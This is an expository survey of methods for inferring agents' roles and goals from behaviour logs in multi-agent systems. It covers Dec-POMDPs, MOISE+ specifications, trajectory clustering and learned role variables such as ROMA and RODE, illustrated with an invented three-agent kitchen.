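# Inferring the Roles and Goals of Agents from Their Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems

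## What can be seen of an agent, and what is inferred from it

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, such as players in a video game, robots in a warehouse, a rescue team, or several copies of a language model working on one piece of software. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. An observer often has little to go on except logs, and wants to work out from these which agent does which job, what each agent is trying to achieve, and whether the division of labour is the one the designers intended. The methods come from several fields, including reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), cognitive science, sociology, and a branch of software engineering that describes organisations of artificial agents in formal terms.

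Some systems state their agents' goals explicitly, so an observer doesn't have to infer them. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed teams for a version of the game Bomberman on top of a software layer that sends each agent its next goal when the previous one is complete. An agent that has committed to exploring the map gets the goal of finding an unexplored area, marks it as satisfied, and then gets the goal of moving there. Anyone who reads those messages knows the explorer's goal. Agents that learn from reward produce no such messages. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the agent's actions bring reward, and those numbers include no entry for "server" or "get the dish to the table", so an observer who uses such words has to justify them from the agent's behaviour.

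Agents built on language models fall somewhere in between, because they produce a great deal of readable text, but the records kept of them are often incomplete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that logging tools commonly keep an agent's inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep its stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Links between agents are also recorded incompletely, so even complete records of two agents may not show that one handed work to the other. Where the reasoning is missing, some tools reconstruct it. Watson, for example, generates candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. The result may be useful, but it is the tool's reconstruction rather than something the agent wrote.

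### A log from a kitchen

In an invented example, three agents run a kitchen. Their designers intended A to be the assistant, B the cook and C the server. An episode is one run of the kitchen from start to finish. The log covers all three agents in one episode and only C in a second.

| Agent | Intended role | Episode | Actions, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | assistant | 1 | fetch, chop, pass, fetch, chop, pass |
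| B | cook | 1 | take, cook, plate, take, cook, plate |
| C | server | 1 | wait, wait, serve, chop, pass, serve |
| C | server | 2 | wait, serve, wait, serve, wait, serve |

Each row lists one agent's actions in order. The rows are not synchronised, so C's fourth action may not have happened at the same time as A's fourth.

An observation is the information an agent receives at a given step. For example, C might observe whether a dish is on the counter. An action is what the agent then does. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its observations and actions in one episode, and a joint trajectory contains the trajectories of all the agents. The table omits the observations, so it contains only half of each trajectory.

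Even the word "chop" involves some interpretation, because somebody decided that a certain stretch of activity counts as one chop and that C's chop is the same kind of event as A's. In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) let users supply the mapping from raw observations and actions to labels. Their experiments include a cooking game with a chef, an assistant and a server. Wang and colleagues warn that converting language-model logs from different systems into one format does not guarantee that the same label means the same thing in each.

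An agent produces a trajectory by following a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The table shows only a few of the agent's choices, in the situations that happened to come up, and not the policy itself.

### The decision process behind the log

The usual formal setting for cooperating agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define as an extension of single-agent planning. Time moves in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which the agents may be unable to see in full. Every agent picks an action on the strength of its own observations. The combination of all their actions then determines, with some randomness, the next state, what each agent observes next, and a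 single reward for the whole team. Soulé and colleagues write this in one line:

⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩

S is the set of states, Aᵢ the set of actions available to agent i, and Ωᵢ the set of observations agent i can receive. T gives the probability of each next state, O the probability of each observation, and R the reward. γ is the discount factor, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

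A policy in this setting is usually a function of an agent's history, its trajectory so far. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) for the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. A joint policy is a set of policies, one per agent, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so agents in the model can coordinate only through what each has seen and what their policies fixed beforehand. If B starts cooking just after A passes an ingredient in a log, either B observed something that depended on the pass or B's policy has the right timing built in.

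Some authors, including Soulé and colleagues, use a simpler definition in which a policy depends only on the latest observation. Amato warns that such "reactive" policies can perform arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. The choice of definition also changes what an observer may conclude. In episode 1, C waits twice and then serves. If C's policy is reactive and deterministic, C must have observed something new before serving. If C has memory, it may have counted two waits and then served, even though the counter in front of it had not changed.

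A very large number of policies can fit the same log. Suppose C can receive two observations (dish ready, no dish), can choose among four actions (wait, serve, chop, pass), and acts for six steps. Amato's counting method gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 observation histories at which C has to choose. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each, so there are 4⁶³ such policies, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷. C's two episodes start with the same action and diverge at the second, so under a deterministic policy C must have observed different things after the first step. Together the episodes therefore show C's choice at 11 of the 63 histories. That leaves 4⁵² policies, or about 2 × 10³¹, that fit the record perfectly. Most of them are absurd, but an observer who calls C a server is still assuming that C's policy is among the small fraction in which C goes on serving in situations the log doesn't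 cover.

The Dec-POMDP has no term for a role or for an individual agent's goal, and its reward is shared by the whole team. (Agents with separate or opposed rewards need a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the cooperative case.) A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's actions are directed at bringing about. Saying that B's goal is a plated dish adds a description that the formalism does not contain, namely that B is working towards the plated dish on the way to a reward that all three agents share. Inverse planning produces descriptions of this kind by inferring which goals would make the observed actions sensible.

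One way to try to avoid guesswork is to compute what an ideal team would do for every purpose it could have, then compare the results with the log. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this computation is hard. With two or more agents, deciding whether a joint policy can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Ideal behaviour can be computed for a toy kitchen, but Amato notes that most real-world cases are intractable to solve optimally, so a method that relies on ideal behaviour generally has to approximate it.

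### Writing an organisation down

The vocabulary of roles and missions comes from people who design multi-agent systems and want to describe the organisation separately from the agents' code. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) describes a deliberately small model for doing this, Agent/Group/Role (AGR). A group is a set of agents that share some characteristic, and a role is an agent's functional position in a group. Every agent plays at least one role, and two agents can communicate only if they belong to the same group.

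Ferber and colleagues kept beliefs, desires and goals out of their model on principle. An organisation specifies what behaviour to expect from an agent but not how the agent produces it, so an ant colony is an organisation just as a company is. They remark that an observer far enough away cannot tell whether the ants or the humans act on intentions. This is convenient for a designer, who can fill a role with any agent that behaves suitably, but it is the main difficulty for an observer who wants to know the agents' goals.

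A related model, MOISE (Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms), uses similar concepts: roles, links between roles, and groups. According to the survey *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), Hannoun and colleagues proposed it as a set of rules that constrain agents' behaviour. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (2002), Hübner, Sichman and Boissier extended it into MOISE+ because the original had no explicit global plan and made an organisation's structure depend too heavily on its functioning. They illustrate each of the three parts of MOISE+ with a soccer team.

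The structural part contains roles, groups and links. A role is a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it has joined a group in that role. Roles can inherit from one another. For example, "attacker" inherits from "player", so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers. The three kinds of link, from weakest to strongest, are acquaintance, which allows an agent to keep a representation of another agent; communication, which allows it to talk to that agent; and authority, which allows it to control that agent. Each link implies the weaker ones. A group specifies how many of each role and subgroup it needs. The soccer team needs exactly one leader, one or two coaches, a defence group and an attack group. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the specification declares them compatible, as it does for leader and back.

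The functional part breaks a top goal, such as scoring, into a tree of subgoals with three operators: achieve these in sequence, achieve exactly one of these, or achieve these in parallel. To score, the team first gets the ball to midfield, then into the attack field, then kicks it at the opponent's goal. Each plan can have a success rate, since achieving the subgoals does not always achieve the goal above them. The scheme then distributes the goals among missions, which are sets of goals that an agent commits to together. One mission in the example has two goals: a left midfielder has the ball, and a left midfielder has passed it to a left attacker. An agent with this mission tries to get the ball only after the ball has reached midfield.

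The deontic part, which covers duties and permissions, connects roles with missions. The expression per(ρ, m, tc) means that an agent in role ρ may commit to mission m during the periods tc, and obl(ρ, m, tc) means that it must. An obligation implies the corresponding permission. In the soccer team, the goalkeeper may commit to the mission at the root of the scoring scheme, and so may launch an attack. Once it does, the midfielders and attackers must commit to their own missions in the scheme.

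Such a document is an intended specification, which sets out the roles, missions, permissions and obligations that the designers laid down. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their agents are autonomous, and the model does not cover whether or how an agent will follow the norms. Agents may also have private goals that MOISE+ does not cover. The behaviours that the structure allows overlap only partly with those that achieve the organisation's purpose, so an agent can follow every rule of its role and contribute nothing to that purpose. An observer who has both the full specification and the full log can therefore still be unsure what an agent was doing.

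The counterpart is the inferred specification, which an analyst reconstructs from trajectories. Soulé and colleagues infer MOISE+ specifications this way, concentrating on roles, missions, permissions and obligations. They consider links and compatibilities to come with the roles, and plans with the missions.

### Three meanings of "role"

Social scientists were already using the word "role" inconsistently before computer scientists borrowed it. Biddle's encyclopedia entry *Role Theory* traces the idea to a comparison of social life with the theatre, which three authors developed in different directions in the early 1930s. Social scientists have since used "role" to mean a social position, the behaviour characteristic of people in that position, or the expectations that others share about that behaviour, often without noticing that their colleagues meant something else. Work on artificial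 agents is similarly inconsistent, though the competing meanings are slightly different.

For a designer, a role is a label with duties attached. Roles work this way in MOISE+ and in MetaGPT, a framework that assigns software-engineering jobs to language models through their prompts. C is the server from the moment the designers declare it, regardless of what C does next.

A role can also be a pattern of behaviour that recurs across episodes and that different agents could take on. The experiment in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) depends on distinguishing such patterns from the designer's labels. It puts different language models together with a two-line prompt that assigns no roles, and examines whether roles form anyway. Soulé and colleagues call roles "implicit" when trained agents settle into stable, specialised behaviours that complement one another.

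If sociology is a guide, such a regularity reveals less than it seems to about the rules an agent is under. Biddle reports the objection that people conform for reasons other than norms, including their own preferences. One school of role theorists holds that people who face common problems in similar circumstances tend to end up behaving alike. Similarly, an agent that starts next to the serving hatch may do a lot of serving because it is near the hatch rather than because a rule requires it.

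Network analysts use "role" to mean an agent's position in a web of relations. They draw each agent as a node and each exchange as a link, and look for nodes with similar patterns of links. *Role Discovery in Networks* (Rossi and Ahmed, 2014) sets out the main definitions. Under structural equivalence, two nodes have the same role if they have exactly the same neighbours, like two cooks who are supplied by one assistant and plate for one server. Rossi and Ahmed object that this confuses similarity with closeness, since two such nodes can never be more than two links apart. Under regular equivalence, the neighbours need only have matching roles, so cooks in separate restaurants can share a role, but a single network may allow several valid groupings. Under both definitions, roles differ from communities, which are densely connected clusters. The assistant, cook and server of one kitchen may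 form a community while holding three different roles.

In *OpenLife*, for example, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents for about twelve weeks and charted who mentioned and replied to whom on the chat service Discord. Others addressed the agent sami most often, which made it the hub. The agent liv addressed others most, and nyx stayed at the edge. The researchers found these positions by counting messages, without considering what the messages were about or what the agents wanted. Some mentions had passed through a relay bot, so the researchers reattributed them to the original speakers to keep the bot from taking the speakers' place in the graph.

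### The intended kitchen, and agent C

The kitchen's designers decided that the server may only wait and serve, and that it must serve every plated dish. MOISE+ can express the duty to serve directly as obl(server, m, Any), where m is a mission with the single goal that every plated dish reaches a table and Any means at all times. The limit to waiting and serving is too fine-grained for MOISE+, whose permissions apply to missions rather than single actions. For such cases, Soulé and colleagues add a "role action guide" that gives the allowed actions for each combination of history and new observation.

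C only waits and serves in episode 2, but in episode 1 it also chops and passes, which otherwise only A does. C is labelled a server in both episodes. Judging by its behaviour, it could be a server that acted outside its role once, a general helper that mostly finds serving to do, or an agent that switches between two roles. On a network diagram, C receives dishes from B. C may also have supplied B with an ingredient in episode 1, but the log doesn't record who received the pass.

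These descriptions lead to different predictions. If C chops whenever A falls behind, slowing A down should make C chop more, whereas it should make no difference if the chop was a mistake by a badly trained policy. We cannot tell from the table which is right, because it omits C's observations and does not align the rows in time, so we cannot check whether A was behind at that moment or whether a finished dish was on the counter while C was at the chopping board. C's goal is just as uncertain. An agent trying to get dishes to tables and an agent trying to keep the whole kitchen running could both have taken the same actions in episode 2.

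## Finding roles by grouping similar behaviour

An observer can learn something about C without knowing what it wants. If a role is a recurring pattern of behaviour, similar stretches of behaviour should belong to the same role. Clustering algorithms group similar items without labelled examples, so analysts use them to look for roles in logs. The analyst chooses features that describe the behaviour, cuts the trajectories into pieces, defines a distance between pieces, clusters them, picks the number of clusters, and names each cluster. Any of these choices can change which roles the analyst finds.

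### Features, windows and distances

In their paper on *RolX*, a method for finding roles in networks, Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues (2012) call the problem "ill-defined" until someone chooses the features, because the same data can yield infinitely many features. In the kitchen, an analyst who records where agents stand will group those near the serving hatch, while one who records their actions will group those that serve.

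Agents may also change roles during an episode, so analysts often cut each trajectory into short windows and cluster the windows. Cutting C's first episode into windows of three actions gives "wait, wait, serve" and "chop, pass, serve", and the second window looks more like an assistant's work than a server's. Windows of two actions give "wait, wait", "serve, chop" and "pass, serve", which hides C's assisting by putting "chop" and "pass" in separate windows.

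To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each whole episode as one piece. One way to compare two episodes is by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that occurs in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. For C's two episodes, this is the four actions "wait, wait, serve, serve". Dividing four by the six actions in an episode and subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance of 0.33. The longest common subsequence of A's episode and C's first is only "chop, pass", so their distance is 0.67.

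| | A, episode 1 | B, episode 1 | C, episode 1 | C, episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, episode 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B, episode 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, episode 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C, episode 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

This works for short lists of labelled actions. For streams of numbers, such as positions, analysts may use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to line them up before measuring the distance between them. Slow and fast versions of the same movement then count as similar. Analysts can also train a neural network called an autoencoder to compress each window into a few numbers, called an embedding, and rebuild the window from them. Windows with nearby embeddings count as similar.

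Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, found that the results of clustering depend a good deal on how the behaviour is represented. They clustered recordings of robots doing tasks such as putting vegetables in a pot, and checked whether the clusters changed when the robot moved from one subtask to the next, which they estimated from the opening and closing of the gripper. Embeddings from the robot's own policy had an average F1 score of 0.23, against 0.13 for readings of the robot's own body and 0.11 for a general-purpose image model. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed and false segments.) Even the best score is low, partly because a segment had to overlap closely with the true one to count. An observer who has only logs can't get the policy's embeddings. The same procedure is used to find roles in a team, although the clusters here are phases of one robot's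 task.

### Clustering the kitchen

Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The analyst then picks a distance, called the cut, and ignores merges beyond it. In the kitchen, C's two episodes merge first, at 0.33. A cut at 0.5 leaves three clusters (A, B, and C's two episodes), which match the three intended roles.

Merging further requires a rule for the distance between A and a cluster with two members. Single linkage uses the closest pair, which gives 0.67. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, which gives 1, and average linkage gives 0.83. Under single linkage, a cut just above 0.67 merges the assistant and the server because C chopped and passed once, leaving the kitchen with two roles. Under the other linkage rules, the same cut still gives three roles. A cut below 0.33 gives four, with C in a different role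 each time. Nothing in the log favours one cut over another, so the number of roles depends on the analyst's threshold. Soulé and colleagues also cluster trajectories in TEMM, their method for reconstructing a whole organisation.

With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between items and their centres. Sequences of actions have no average, so we can describe each episode by how often each action occurs. C's first episode becomes two waits, two serves, one chop and one pass.

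With k = 3, the best grouping is again the intended one. With k = 2, the best grouping puts A with B and leaves C on its own, although A and B have no action in common. Its total squared distance is 14. Putting A with C gives 16, because that cluster would also include C's second episode, in which C does nothing that A does. An analyst who asks for two roles may therefore find the assistant grouped with the server or with the cook, depending on the method.

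Some algorithms leave unusual items out of the clusters. *Divergent Paths* (2026) used one of these, HDBSCAN, to cluster the steps of language-model agents, and collected the leftover steps in a single outlier state. This keeps rare behaviour from distorting the main groups, but C's spell of assisting could end up among the outliers, even though someone checking whether C kept to its role would want to see it.

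### Choosing the number of roles

The Davies-Bouldin index is a common way to compare different numbers of clusters. For clusters j and k, it uses the ratio

R = (Sⱼ + Sₖ) / M

where S is the average distance of a cluster's members from its centre, and M is the distance between the two centres. R is small when both clusters are compact and far apart. The index takes each cluster's largest R, meaning its worst overlap with any other cluster, and averages these values, so a lower index is better.

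With the kitchen's action counts, three clusters score 0.21 and the two k-means clusters score 0.84, so three is better by this index. But four clusters of one episode each score a perfect 0, because a single item has no spread. Analysts therefore have to limit how many clusters they try, and that limit depends partly on how many roles they judge plausible.

The threshold can greatly affect how many behaviour patterns clustering finds, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from the Test*. They looked for flaws in trained agents and used dynamic time warping and hierarchical clustering to group the trajectories that started from situations where they had found a flaw. They set each threshold as a fraction of the largest merge distance. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, they counted an average of 100.2 patterns at a threshold of 0.10, 25.4 at 0.20 and 3.8 at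 0.30. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the averages were 4.2, 3.2 and 3.0. A claim that there are about three patterns is much safer for MountainCar, because it hardly depends on the threshold.

Researchers sometimes choose the number of clusters to suit their purpose. Bauer and colleagues call it "more of a user choice", since it determines how much detail the user sees. *ExRole* (2026), a method for teams of language models, uses three clusters on one task to fit a budget of three agents. Choosing the number this way is reasonable if the clusters are only a convenient summary, but it gives no evidence that a team really has that many roles.

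### Football and StarCraft

Silva and Chernova (2019), in *Unsupervised Role Discovery Using Temporal Observations of Agents*, applied the whole procedure to two games. One was a half-hour football match with eight players a side. They wanted roles based on behaviour rather than field position, so they left out the players' coordinates and used each player's distance from the two goals and the ball, and the number of teammates and opponents within ten metres. These features still contain most of the information about position, because the distances from the two goals determine where a player is, except for whether it is to the left or right of the line between them. They cut the match into 5,700 windows of 16 samples, each about a second long.

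The other game was StarCraft, in which players command armies of units. The features included a unit's health, its distance from the nearest base, and how many allies and enemies were nearby. Silva and Chernova left out the unit's type and whether it was attacking, since these would have made the task trivial. They had 538,000 windows of about eight seconds for training and 1,125,000 for evaluation.

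They tried two autoencoders. One used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The other joined all the steps of a window into one long list of numbers and compressed that. They clustered the embeddings with either k-means or deep clustering, a further stage of training that adjusts the network to make the clusters more distinct. For comparison, they also ran k-means on the raw features of single moments and of whole windows. For each model, they chose the number of clusters from 2 to 10 that gave the lowest Davies-Bouldin index.

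For football, they also measured continuity, the proportion of time steps at which a player keeps the role it had one step earlier.

| Model | Football roles | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features, whole windows | 2 | 88.58% |
| Raw features, single moments | 2 | 87.29% |
| LSTM with k-means | 4 | 77.08% |
| LSTM with deep clustering | 4 | 71% |
| Linear autoencoder with k-means | 5 | 69.29% |
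| Linear autoencoder with deep clustering | 7 | 56.83% |

The raw-feature models have the highest continuity, but their roles reveal little about behaviour. The two roles are "in my half" and "in my opponent's half", so a player changes role only by crossing the halfway line. A model with a single role would score 100%. Continuity falls as the number of roles rises, so part of the gap between 77% and 57% comes from having seven roles rather than four. Silva and Chernova preferred the LSTM models partly because, when they watched the match with the roles marked in colour, players in the linear models often flickered between roles while seeming to do the same thing.

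The researchers also watched the match to name the LSTM's four roles: attacker, midfielder, defensive midfielder and defender. The names are sensible, but they were chosen by the people who built the method rather than by someone independent, such as a coach who hadn't seen the clusters. The researchers' expectations also partly determined the number of roles. Because a football match has more than two roles, they took two clusters as a sign that a model had learned nothing interesting, and they set aside two other clustering methods that consistently gave two.

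In StarCraft, the raw-feature models separated living units from dead ones, probably because Silva and Chernova replaced a dead unit's missing values with −1. The LSTM roles were more useful. To test them, the researchers described each army by the share of its units in each role, so an army of 5 workers, 10 defenders and 10 attackers became (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). At ten points in each game, they predicted the winner from the most similar games in the data. The role shares predicted the winner significantly better than the raw features of every unit did.

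The roles therefore retain information that matters for winning. However, Silva and Chernova suspect that the raw data did badly because it was too noisy for a predictor trained on only about 200 games. Another short summary, such as the mix of unit types, might also have helped, but they did not compare the roles with one. In another test, they predicted each unit's distance from its base using its other features, and adding the unit's role improved the predictions. This result is harder to interpret because they had used that distance to find the roles.

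### Roles as places in a formation

Sports analysts often want roles based on position. *Large-Scale Analysis of Soccer Matches Using Spatiotemporal Tracking Data* (Bialkowski, Lucey and colleagues, 2014) uses about 400 million data points from a season of professional football to compare positions over time, even as players move around and swap places. If a winger and a striker swap for ten minutes, their average positions move closer together, so the researchers updated each player's role in every frame.

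*Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football* (Baouan, 2025) describes a 2016 version of the method, which starts by giving each player a separate role with an average location and a spread. In each frame, it reassigns the eleven players to the eleven roles in the most likely way. It then recalculates the locations and spreads, and repeats both steps until they settle. This is close to k-means, except that every role must have exactly one player at a time. Nobody has to choose the number of roles, because it equals the number of players. The one-player-per-role rule doesn't apply in the kitchen, where A and C can both chop at once and nobody has to take over serving when C stops.

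Baouan's own model replaces the single best assignment with probabilities, because when two players are close together the data may not show whether they have swapped roles. He tested it on simulated data with two roles whose holders swapped 20% of the time. Both methods did well when the roles were far apart, but when they were close together, choosing the best assignment gave biased estimates of their locations, while the probabilistic model stayed accurate. The bias arises because a player who strays towards the other role's area is counted as holding that role, which pushes the two estimated locations apart.

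Eleven players can fill eleven roles in 39,916,800 ways, so Baouan first discards the assignments that the data make very unlikely. He also lets the formation change during a match, for example between attack and defence. For the French team Rennes in a 2022 match, the version with one fixed formation found a 4–3–3, the team's official formation that day. Inferred roles can seldom be checked against an outside record like this.

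### Roles in a network

Henderson and colleagues look for roles in who interacts with whom. They describe each node by features such as its number of neighbours and the number of links among those neighbours, then add averages of these features over the neighbours, and so on outwards. This avoids the strict definitions of equivalence that Rossi and Ahmed set out, since two nodes need only have similar features. The features form a table V with one row per node, which RolX approximates as a product of two smaller tables:

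V ≈ GF

G records how strongly each node belongs to each role, and F records what each role contributes to the features. A node can belong to several roles at once, so C could be mostly a server and partly an assistant. Baouan's players, by contrast, hold exactly one role at any moment, and his probabilities express uncertainty about which one.

RolX chooses the number of roles that best compresses the data. For each candidate number, it adds the bits needed to write down G and F to the bits needed to correct their errors, then picks the smallest total. Extra roles reduce the errors but take more bits to describe. This method needs no threshold, but the totals can be nearly tied. For a network of 1,589 scientists linked by co-authorship, at the best level of numerical precision, three roles took 22,149 bits, four took 22,198 and five took 22,245, a difference of less than half a percent.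 Henderson and colleagues describe four roles, including authors who bridge different groups and authors in tightly knit ones.

They also tested whether roles carry over to a new network. They trained a program on data from one organisation's computer network to predict whether a machine mainly handled web traffic, address lookups or file sharing, then applied it to another organisation's network, recorded about a year later. Predictions from nine roles were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the 373 original features. There was no reliable difference between roles and features when the program was applied across different days on the first network. Communities couldn't carry over to a new network, because they are tied to particular nodes.

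### Using the clusters to predict a partner

Clusters that capture something real about how agents behave should also help predict what an unfamiliar agent will do. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an artificial player that relies on this idea in a two-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the trajectories of other artificial players to predict a player's next few actions. They grouped the embeddings with k-means and chose the number of clusters by silhouette analysis, which checks whether items are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. They then trained TALENTS with simulated partners from each cluster and gave it the partner's cluster as an input.

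TALENTS has to work out a new partner's cluster during play. At each step it uses every cluster to predict the partner's next action, and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. Every cluster keeps a little weight, so TALENTS can change its estimate if the partner changes strategy. This would suit an agent like C, which may move between serving and assisting. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without this feature failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

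When paired with unfamiliar artificial partners, TALENTS scored higher than two other artificial players in three of four kitchens. In the open kitchen, for example, with one set of training partners, TALENTS averaged 842, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for a player trained directly with the original partners. GAMMA also trains with simulated partners but doesn't cluster them. In the fourth kitchen, where the layout forces a strict division of labour, the directly trained player did best. The researchers think many of the simulated partners there were too unskilled or uncooperative for TALENTS to learn much from. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other players. The clusters evidently help a player anticipate its partner, though a different grouping of the same strategies might have worked just as well.

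## Roles that agents develop during training

Researchers use clustering to look for roles in behaviour that agents have already produced. They can also build roles into training by giving each agent a hidden variable that its policy depends on and whose meaning is learned during training. They do this mainly to improve team performance, but an observer with access to the network could also read an agent's role directly from the variable, if its values correspond to anything a person would call a role.

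### Why agents that share a network behave alike

Agents in a team often share one neural network, which takes each agent's own observations as input and is trained on the experience of all of them. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that this effectively multiplies the training data by the number of matching agents, but also makes those agents behave identically. In the kitchen, if A and C shared a network and had seen the same things, they would have the same action probabilities. Both might then head for the chopping board while a finished dish was left on the counter.

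A simple remedy is to add an identifying number to each agent's observation. The network can then treat A and C differently, but it may still not learn to do so. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes this failure to interference between the agents' gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the network. An adjustment that helps A chop may make C worse at serving, and mixing identifiers with observations increases this interference.

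*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that in tasks with several distinct phases, a shared policy does worse than separate ones mainly because of "gradient dilution", not conflict between gradients. If M phases need unrelated adjustments, the average adjustment has a cosine similarity of only 1/√M with each of them (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The adjustments don't oppose each other, but averaging them weakens each one. The measured similarity fell from 0.675 with two phases to 0.195 with 20, close to the 0.707 and 0.224 that the formula gives. Neither techniques for removing gradient conflicts nor larger networks made the shared policy perform as well as separate ones. The same problem could plausibly occur when agents with many different roles share a policy.

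Giving each agent a separate network lets agents behave differently, but then no agent learns from another's experience. Role-based methods are a compromise that keeps a shared network and adds a role variable z. The policy becomes π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given history h and role z, and agents with similar roles share most of what they learn. Agents can also be made to differ without a role variable. For example, *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) gives each agent its own mask over parts of a shared network.

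### Making roles identifiable from behaviour

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a role made up of three numbers. At every step, a network turns the agent's current observation into a probability distribution over roles, and ROMA samples a role from it. A second network turns the role into the weights of the agent's policy.

Roles of this kind could change at every step and have little to do with what an agent does over time. The researchers therefore wanted to make an agent's role identifiable from its trajectory, and used mutual information to express this. The mutual information between X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y:

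I(X; Y) = E[log (p(x | y) / p(x))]

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be an assistant or a server, which is one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between its role and its trajectory is one bit if the trajectory always reveals the role, about 0.53 bits if the trajectory indicates the correct role nine times out of ten, and zero if assistants and servers behave alike. The measure does not depend on what the roles mean, so two roles that consisted only of standing on the left and standing on the right would also score one bit.

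ROMA tries to maximise the mutual information between an agent's role and its past trajectory, given its current observation. It trains a network to predict the role from the trajectory, and penalises differences between this prediction and the distribution the role was drawn from. Taken literally, the objective can never rise above zero, because the role depends only on the current observation, and the past trajectory adds no information about the role once that observation is known. The penalty can still keep roles close to what an agent's history would predict, which should make them steadier. This fits the experiments, where the penalty made training more stable but improved performance only slightly on its own.

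A second term, for specialisation, mattered more. For each pair of agents i and j, it asks that

I(ρᵢ; τⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

The first term measures how well j's trajectory τⱼ fits i's role ρᵢ, d is a learned measure of how much the two agents' trajectories differ, and U is a threshold. A pair of agents can meet the condition by having similar roles or by behaving differently. Training also pushes as many values of d as possible to zero, which keeps the set of roles small.

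The researchers tested ROMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, they plotted the agents' roles at several moments. The roles grouped by position at step 1 and by remaining health at step 8, when the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire and the others fell back. A person might well call the Marines in front "shields", but the dead Marines also formed a group, so not every group corresponded to a job in the battle.

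### Roles as sets of actions

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as a set of actions that an agent may choose from while it holds the role. RODE first trains a network to predict an agent's next observation and the team's reward from the agent's action, its current observation and the other agents' actions. The network learns to represent each action as a list of 20 numbers, with similar lists for actions that have similar effects. K-means clustering then groups the actions by these lists, and each group becomes the action set of one role. The sets stay fixed for the rest of training. A "role selector" gives each agent a role every few steps, usually five. Each role has its own policy, which chooses actions from that role's set.

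On a map called corridor, where six units face 24 enemies, RODE found three groups of actions, which serve as its roles: moving north or east (towards the enemy), moving south or west (away from it), and attacking. These groups are easy to interpret because one can list their actions, but they are closer to manoeuvres than to roles. In the episode the researchers describe, all six agents began with the same movement role. One agent then drew most of the enemies away while the others fought the rest. A person would call that agent a decoy, but none of RODE's three roles is "decoy", and the behaviour shows only in how the agent moved relative to the others.

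RODE had the best results on 10 of SMAC's 14 maps, including all nine in the benchmark's hard and super hard categories. On easy maps, it typically needed more training than the methods it was compared with.

### Learning roles by comparing agents

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ACORM, which computes roles from an agent's whole history. One network summarises the history as an embedding, and another turns the embedding into a role representation. From time to time, k-means clusters the agents' embeddings. ACORM then treats agents in the same cluster as having the same role, and adjusts the role representations by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes the rest apart:

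L = −log (Σ exp(s) over agents in the same cluster / Σ exp(s) over all other agents)

Here s is the similarity between two agents' role representations. A lower L means that agents resemble their own cluster more than the others. Minimising L raises a lower bound on the mutual information between roles and their representations. ACORM also uses the representations during training to estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's success.

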